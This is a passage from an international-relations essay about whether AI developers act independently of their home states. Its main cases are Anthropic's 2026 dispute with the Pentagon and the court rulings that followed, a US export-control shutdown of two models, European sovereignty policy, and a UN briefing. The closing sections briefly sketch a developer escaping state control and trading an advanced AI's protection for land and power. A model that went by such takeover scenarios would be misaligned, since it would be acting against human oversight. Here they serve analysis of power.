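Anthropic's directors, like the East India Company's, live under the government that claims authority over them. In 2026 the company refused a demand from the Pentagon, and the Trump administration responded by trying to cut it off from all federal business and from every defence contractor. In June officials went further by using export controls against two of its models. Both episodes bear on whether an AI developer is independent because its home state actually used some of its powers. A counterexample to Waltz would have to show the government seriously trying to impose a rule and failing because of the company's own strength.

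### What each side wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute. National security agencies used special versions, called Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The rules let them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human decision.

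In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

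The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thought that the president and the law, rather than a supplier's terms of service, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical worry. By his account, Anthropic had said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An army has good reason not to want to do that in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

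Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but the company had much less control than that. Its limits on the use of Claude were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Musk, by contrast, could order Starlink switched off over Kherson.

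Anthropic's leverage came from the models it had not yet delivered. Engineers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software, so they have to train a replacement. If the Pentagon kept the version it had, it would soon fall behind customers who could buy the next one. Eden and colleagues found the same advantage among multinationals whose technology kept improving. But the Pentagon could buy from competitors, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of its break with Anthropic.

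### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

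Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

That last order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from them. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have forced each of them to choose between the military and Anthropic.

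At a hearing on 24 March, the government's own lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement ordering the boycott had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know" (Lin 2026, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). The boycott therefore failed because no statute allowed it, and Anthropic's commercial or technical strength had little to do with the outcome.

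The government never invoked the Defense Production Act either, so nobody learned whether the law could make Anthropic supply an unrestricted model or train a new one. Officials may have doubted that it could, or feared ruining a useful company, as jhallard's thought experiment would suggest. They may also have seen no need, since Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

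### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth made two designations on 3 March, each under a different statute, though news reports often describe only one. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation in San Francisco and the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The San Francisco case also covered the orders Trump and Hegseth had issued on 27 February.

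| | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks it | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes it down | 25 September: judges uphold it, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

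In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment. She noted that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. But her injunction only restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. Judge Lin (2026) wrote in her order that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from changing suppliers.

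The D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, but it considered this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during the US war with Iran. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, celebrated the decision as a "stay", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, although Anthropic had requested a stay and the court had denied it.

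After the April decision, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Anthropic on Pentagon work, but they could still use Claude for other customers. These restrictions were much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had announced, and Anthropic could survive them.

### Why the courts reached different results

By August the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have a hidden way into models already in use, and relied mostly on its lack of trust in the company. In her final ruling, Lin noted that Michael had written a memorandum on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, then emailed Amodei two days later about a new contract, saying "we are very close here." She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company and did not fear sabotage. She permanently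 blocked the § 3252 designation and both February orders, but repeated that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

Supporters of the government criticised Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) agreed that judges should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

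Two of the three judges in Washington accepted a similar argument. They asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. If the model refused to cooperate during fighting, soldiers might die. The majority held that this risk was enough under § 4713, even if Anthropic had no bad intentions.

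The two courts also read some of the same facts differently. The refused questions seem to have come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. On free speech, the Washington majority found that Hegseth had acted because negotiations over a contract term failed, and saw no link to Anthropic's public statements.

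The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought § 4713 also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticized the ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asking whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

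This is a fair worry about how officials might treat other contractors. If the ruling stands, the government can threaten to exclude an American supplier over a disagreement about terms, without showing that the supplier is hostile. That gives it more leverage over companies that depend on defence work. But the government can still only stop buying, so a company that does not need the Pentagon's money can refuse its terms.

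On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

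Anthropic also had many allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. Kennecott had relied on similar alliances in Chile. Anthropic's allies gave it influence within the American political system but didn't make it a separate unit.

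### What the break cost

By the end of the year, the Pentagon contract was worth very little to Anthropic. Its two-year maximum of $200 million was slightly more than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The wider measures were more threatening. Within days of the February orders, customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic, worried about working with it. The company told the court in San Francisco that its 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars if the measures Lin had blocked took effect again.

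Refusing the Pentagon may also have attracted customers. The judges in Washington cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the app store. On 19 November, with the § 4713 designation still in force, the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the offering raised more money than any previous one. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could prosper without the Pentagon, though they might not have if its cloud suppliers had been forced to stop serving it.

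The government found it hard to do without Anthropic altogether. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while others were removing Claude.

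Michael explained in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it was particularly good at finding and fixing flaws in software. Officials who had called Anthropic a threat to national security still wanted its newest model and had to deal with the company to get it, which is the best evidence in the dispute that Anthropic had power of its own. But Anthropic wanted the government to have Mythos and helped national security agencies for free, so the episode does not show what would have happened if it had refused.

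By November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or anything else that Anthropic refused to allow. He also said that Anthropic barred the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, but the court records mention only surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Either the terms had changed since the spring, or Michael was describing them loosely.

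Neither side had yielded on the clause that started the dispute. The Pentagon refused to accept a supplier that set limits on use, and Anthropic still insisted on them. Both could hold out because the Pentagon had other AI developers to buy from and Anthropic had other customers. Two private companies that failed to agree on a contract could have ended up in much the same position, but Washington could also order the rest of the government to side with the Pentagon.

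### The June shutdown and the voluntary arrangements

The government was far more effective when it wanted a model withdrawn. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. Within days all their users, including those in the United States, had lost access, though they later regained it.

An export rule could affect Americans at home, probably because serving a foreign citizen in California might count as an export, just as showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can. Anthropic could not quickly check the citizenship of customers who reach the model over the internet, so the only safe way to comply at once would be to block everyone.

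It is much easier to force a company to stop doing something, as officials wanted Anthropic to do in June, than to force it to act, as they wanted in February. A company can argue for months about whether it must retrain a model, but it can withdraw one in an afternoon, and its lawyers will usually advise it to do so while they argue. However, the shutdown is weak evidence of what officials could do about a model that a company kept secret, as in Cotra's second route.

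The administration was less forceful in its general rules. Executive Order 14409, the June order on early access to new models, made participation voluntary for developers. This makes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 hard to interpret. The company may have let some customers use the model before others in deference to officials, or to limit the damage if the model malfunctioned.

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic's defeat in Washington, the White House announced another voluntary arrangement, an accord with AI companies. Voluntary terms are often a sign of bargaining power, because a company that had none would simply receive orders. The companies may also have cooperated to avoid something worse, since the government had recently shown it could take two models away from their users. And the government may have had its own reasons to avoid compulsion, such as not wanting to slow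 American companies in their competition with China. The wording of an agreement can't show which of these mattered most.

### How independent the disputes show developers to be

On one reading, 2026 settled the question against the developers. If the government can force a company to withdraw a leading model within days, the company is subject to its authority. Anthropic never claimed otherwise. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the company took its complaints to American courts. Venezuela's oil companies behaved similarly in 1976, when they argued about compensation but accepted that the government could take the industry.

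On the opposing reading, the United States had not absorbed Anthropic, because the Pentagon did not get what it asked for and could not use the newest Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused the military during a war, kept its terms, and ended the year richer.

Both readings are right about the facts they rely on, and they are compatible. The June shutdown is strong evidence that Anthropic is not independent, which is the first requirement for a pole. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that a government can have authority over a company without fully using it. It doesn't weaken the evidence from June, because Anthropic's ability to refuse came mainly from American law. Lin's ruling protected the company's freedom to speak without being punished by officials. Ruggie thought that a sovereign needs others to accept that it has a domain of its own, but the American constitution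 grants this freedom to everyone under it, and American judges decide how far it extends.

The disputes count against a simple version of the absorption argument, in which officials who want a company's technology steadily obtain it. Ten months after the ultimatum was first expected, the Pentagon had less access to Claude for military work than before. It had given up some of the capability to gain control over its own supply chain. A government that does this repeatedly could end up with obedient suppliers and second-best AI, which would weaken it without creating a new pole.

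### What would settle the matter

A dispute would be decisive only if the government ordered a company to act and the company had no legal way left to resist. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring Anthropic to give the Pentagon the files of its newest model, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Anthropic could no longer rely on a sympathetic judge or a badly drafted designation. If it complied, and the Pentagon could run the model and get its successors, absorption would be nearly complete.

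If Anthropic refused, the government would have to enforce the law. It could arrest executives, order the cloud companies to hand over the files, or cut the power to the data centres. The company would show real independence only if it withstood such measures for a sustained period by its own means. Moving to another country that protected it would not be enough, since it would then have a new home state. The researchers resigning, as in jhallard's story, would not be enough either.

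The government might also back down. If it did so because voters objected, the outcome would reflect American politics more than the company's power. If officials wanted to enforce the law but gave up because banks, hospitals or the armed forces could not function while the company withheld its AI, Waltz's critics would have the counterexample they have lacked. Outsiders would find such a case hard to recognise, because embarrassed officials might say they had changed their minds. Historians would need internal records to check that claim.

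## Whether other states balance against the company or its home state

In neorealism, a pole is a unit that others have to plan around, so other governments' plans are the most direct evidence the theory offers of whether a company is one. A government that gives way to a company can disguise its reasons, but other governments can't easily hide what they build, whom they ally with or where they send negotiators. These choices also show whether they fear the company's power or its home state's. If an American AI developer were a pole, other governments would arm against it or seek good relations with it regardless of their view of the US government.

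### What each position predicts

Much of what governments do is consistent with every position. For example, a French model running on French computers would protect France from both a hostile Anthropic and a hostile White House. The positions' predictions differ on narrower points.

| What to look for | The company is a pole | Its home state commands it | It has influence or structural power only |
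|---|---|---|---|
| Whom foreigners ask to guarantee access | The company | The home state | The company for service, the home state for permission |
| Whether they feel safe with another developer from the same country | Yes | No | Usually |
| Whom they ally with | The company, or others who fear it | Other states | Nobody; they bargain |
| What the home state does | Balances against the company too | Directs it | Regulates it and buys from it |

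The second row is the most useful for telling whether a government is balancing against the company or its home state. A government that feared only Anthropic could switch to OpenAI, but switching would not help one that feared Washington, because both companies are American.

### Where Europeans located the switch

Europeans had worried for months about an American "kill switch" before Washington ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly all of them thought Washington controlled the switch. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days later, attributes the cutoff to a "unilateral decision of the US authorities". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could turn off overnight, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико":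 Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of Politico's reporting.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was more careful. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", a complaint that only a government could answer. But he also said the problem was shared and went beyond any single jurisdiction or company.

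These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the order did come from Washington. A fairer test is how Europeans respond when a company withholds a model voluntarily. Anthropic had done this in April, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected users because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The Commission's cybersecurity plan of 7 July may refer to both kinds of decision. According to Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission acknowledges in the plan that the most advanced AI comes mainly from outside the EU and that "non-transparent processes" often determine who can use it. That description fits both a company choosing its early customers and the Commerce Department. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, also describes Europe as dependent on AI that foreign governments and companies control.

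European officials' requests are more informative than their statements. In late June Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his first request was for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, and that he went home without it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined G7 leaders for a working meal that same month, so Europeans had a chance to seek assurances from him too. But a promise from him would have meant little, since he could not have kept it against an American order.

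Europeans regained access through a deal in which they had no apparent role. Fried writes that Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the government see future models before release.

Reiners thinks the fears were overblown, and that officials reacted hastily to an apparent way around the model's safeguards, using the only legal tool they had. In Reiners's view, a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive options than shutting down some of its most profitable companies. Reiners may be right about the motive, but states in a self-help system also plan for what others could do. Ross Douthat points out in his Straits Times column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) that if economies come to depend on American models, the American government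 will control the "on-off switch". He treats the contest between Washington and the companies as a separate struggle.

### Sovereign cloud and AI

The Commission proposed Europe's main response, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the suspension can't have caused it. 24 Chasa's summary traces the earlier momentum to President Trump's behaviour over Greenland and trade with the EU. Those disputes were with the US government, and no AI company was a party to them.

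The package includes a law on cloud computing and AI. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would:

- triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years
- make a "sovereign" cloud and AI service available, meaning one that Europeans can keep running if a foreign power objects
- require member states to assess the risks of depending on particular suppliers
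- help public bodies buy together

The plan would also favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026). The plan's stated aim is to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology. Favouring suppliers by nationality makes sense if the danger comes from their home states, because a government worried about one company becoming too powerful would accept a competitor from the same country.

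Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and very large computing sites. These figures are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract. Bradford's *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial* (2026) puts the AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at nearly $700 billion in 2026 alone.

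European efforts to rely less on foreign technology have had poor results so far. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on non-EU suppliers for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales agreed to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany in partnership with Google, and Spain's Telefónica made a similar deal with Google in Spain. These services may keep data under local control, but an American export order could still stop Google from supplying the technology. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty.

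Mistral, the French company in which many politicians had placed their hopes, was reportedly seeking €3 billion in June. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, told The Decoder that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked both large data centres and enough electricity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe should stop trying to compete with the best American models and instead secure access to them through contracts linked to data-centre investment, backed by credible trade threats. This approach would require binding the companies by contract and influencing the US government through the threats.

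Some of what Europe did after the suspension looks like the opposite of balancing. It joined Pax Silica within weeks, though France first obtained informal assurances that members need not copy American export controls on chips. But Reiners also describes the EU and Canada as looking to band together to strengthen their bargaining position. Scholars call this mixture hedging, in which a state keeps its ties to a stronger power while preparing in case that power turns on it. The EU is hedging against the United States, but its distrust of Chinese technology limits how far it can do so.

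Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper hedge, but governments can't be sure they will get the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that commercial developers might stop releasing open-weight models, and argued that Europe needed several developers of its own.

The US government views Chinese developers much as Europeans view American ones. Fried quotes a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that treats the models of at least seven Chinese companies as instruments of the Chinese Communist Party. American officials therefore restrict access to chips and models for China as a whole, instead of trying to contain DeepSeek or Alibaba as separate powers.

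The smaller powers are also focused on the United States and China. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among those hoping to depend less on the two countries by becoming strong in chips, energy or some other part of the industry. He doubts that many can do it. In 2024 American organisations produced forty notable AI models, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three.

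### Ambassadors and agreements

Governments also deal directly with companies. In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint a technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, and based him in Silicon Valley. The foreign minister who created the post, Anders Samuelsen, compared the big technology companies to new nations.

Klynge's title of ambassador didn't give the companies diplomatic standing. An ambassador to a state presents credentials to its head and has immunity there under a treaty. Google has no head of state to receive credentials and can't grant immunity, and any legal protection a Danish diplomat has in California comes from the United States. Governments also appoint ambassadors for climate and human rights without implying that these are states. Klynge's job was closer to lobbying, except that a small state was trying to influence corporate decisions. In 2020 he left for Microsoft,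 to manage its relations with European governments. Denmark's effort is good evidence for triangular diplomacy, since it would have been pointless if Washington made all the decisions that mattered to Danes.

Agreements with AI developers are closer to procurement. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both cover matters such as using AI in public services, and OpenAI's is explicitly not binding. Britain signed with both companies and remained an American ally, so neither document resembles an alliance.

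OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates is a harder case because it is a huge investment in a strategically important country. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and other partners, as part of a programme it was coordinating with the American government. The chips needed American export licences, so OpenAI could not have made the deal over Washington's objections, as a unit of the international system could have.

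Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Facebook did something similar in February 2021, when it blocked news in Australia for about a week to oppose a bill that would make it pay publishers. It restored news after the government agreed to amendments. Facebook acted for its own reasons, so the episode is better evidence of corporate power than any ambassador or memorandum. Australia bargained with the company and still passed the law.

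OpenAI got less from a similar threat. Bradford recounts that Sam Altman, its chief executive, once suggested that the company might not offer its products in the EU because of EU rules, then withdrew the threat within days. She concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. That may understate the effect leaving could have once hospitals and ministries rely on a model, but Europeans did not depend on one in that way when Altman made the threat.

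### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. France called the meeting because AI models had broken into technology companies' systems that summer, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026).

The executives were invited speakers. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, list them alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, one of the companies the models had attacked. The Council regularly hears from outsiders who can supply information, and had heard from technology companies before. The executives had no vote, and nobody asked for their consent. Russia's representative said that dialogue on AI should be between governments, and Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology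 companies.

Altman and Amodei didn't ask for standing either, but combined expert testimony with lobbying. Altman said the most important decisions could not be made "by labs in San Francisco alone" (The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious accidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

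The briefing does offer one sign of the company's independence from its home state. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. At the same meeting, Amodei asked for common global standards, so an American company was publicly urging other governments to go further than its own government wanted. Nye and Keohane would call this a private foreign policy. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Other governments would like that assurance but can't enforce it, which gives them a reason to listen to him.

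The next day, Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, for talks that included AI, and several technology executives joined them for dinner. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) cites the guest list as a sign that private companies now pursue global power and that middle powers have come late to the table. But only the two governments negotiated. An invitation to dinner shows that a president values a company, perhaps as a source of investment to offer his guest.

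### Whether a company could change sides

An AI company that had quarrelled with its home state might look for a foreign protector, offering its best model in return for electricity, computing power and safety from its former government. Weaker rulers in eighteenth-century India made similar bargains with the East India Company, but there the company supplied the troops, whereas an AI company would be the one needing protection.

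American export controls would prevent most of the bargain, and Washington could prosecute executives who ignored them. The developer could move its model files out of the country in an afternoon, but it would still need enough advanced chips to train its next model, and the controls cover many of those chips even when made and installed abroad.

The developer would also have trouble finding a host. Few countries could resist American pressure to return the technology. China probably could, but it keeps its own technology companies under close control and would hardly give a foreign one more freedom. A European country might suit the developer better, but it would depend on the United States for defence. In either case the developer would come under a new authority.

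After a company moves abroad, its former home state may still claim authority over technology the company developed there. The developer of Manus, an AI agent created in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export-control law.

Individuals can move more easily. The June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models, and the French AI and Digital Council saw a chance to attract engineers working abroad. If enough of these engineers went to France, they could strengthen a French developer and weaken an American one. Their move would shift power between states, as the migration of scientists often has.

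A developer as far ahead as the one Cotra fears, however, might promise a small state protection against every rival in exchange for land and a power station. The host would be betting that the AI could defend it before the United States acted. No developer can make such an offer today, and preparing to make one would probably alarm both Washington and Beijing.

### What balancing against a company would look like

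A state would be balancing against a company if it built up its strength or formed alliances because of what the company could do, even while trusting the company's home state. A government might finance a rival American developer so that no single developer could dictate terms. Several governments might agree to deny a company chips and electricity. The clearest case would be Washington and Beijing cooperating to contain a developer that neither could control. A state might also seek a company's protection against another state, through a commitment from the company that Washington could not cancel.

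The nearest example of a state balancing against a company is Taiwan's response to SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, but its distrust of Elon Musk has led it to build an alternative to Starlink. It has also discussed using Amazon's satellites, which suggests that it fears SpaceX and its owner rather than the United States. Taiwan is balancing against SpaceX in a limited sense, but it is protecting one service, much as an airline might buy from two engine makers. It is not arming against the company or seeking allies to contain it.

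No government is known to have done even this much against an AI developer. The Pentagon reduces its dependence on each AI supplier by using several. But a government has less need to balance against a company it has legal authority over, because it can regulate the company or restrict its exports, as Washington did in June.

The lack of balancing could also come from a mistake. Foreign governments may assume that Washington will control its companies and leave the job to it, as states sometimes leave a dangerous neighbour to an ally. They would then be slow to react if a developer escaped that control, especially if it kept its best model secret. Before the September summit, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Such a system could one day help both governments act against a developer, but it depends on each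 government knowing what the companies on its territory are doing.
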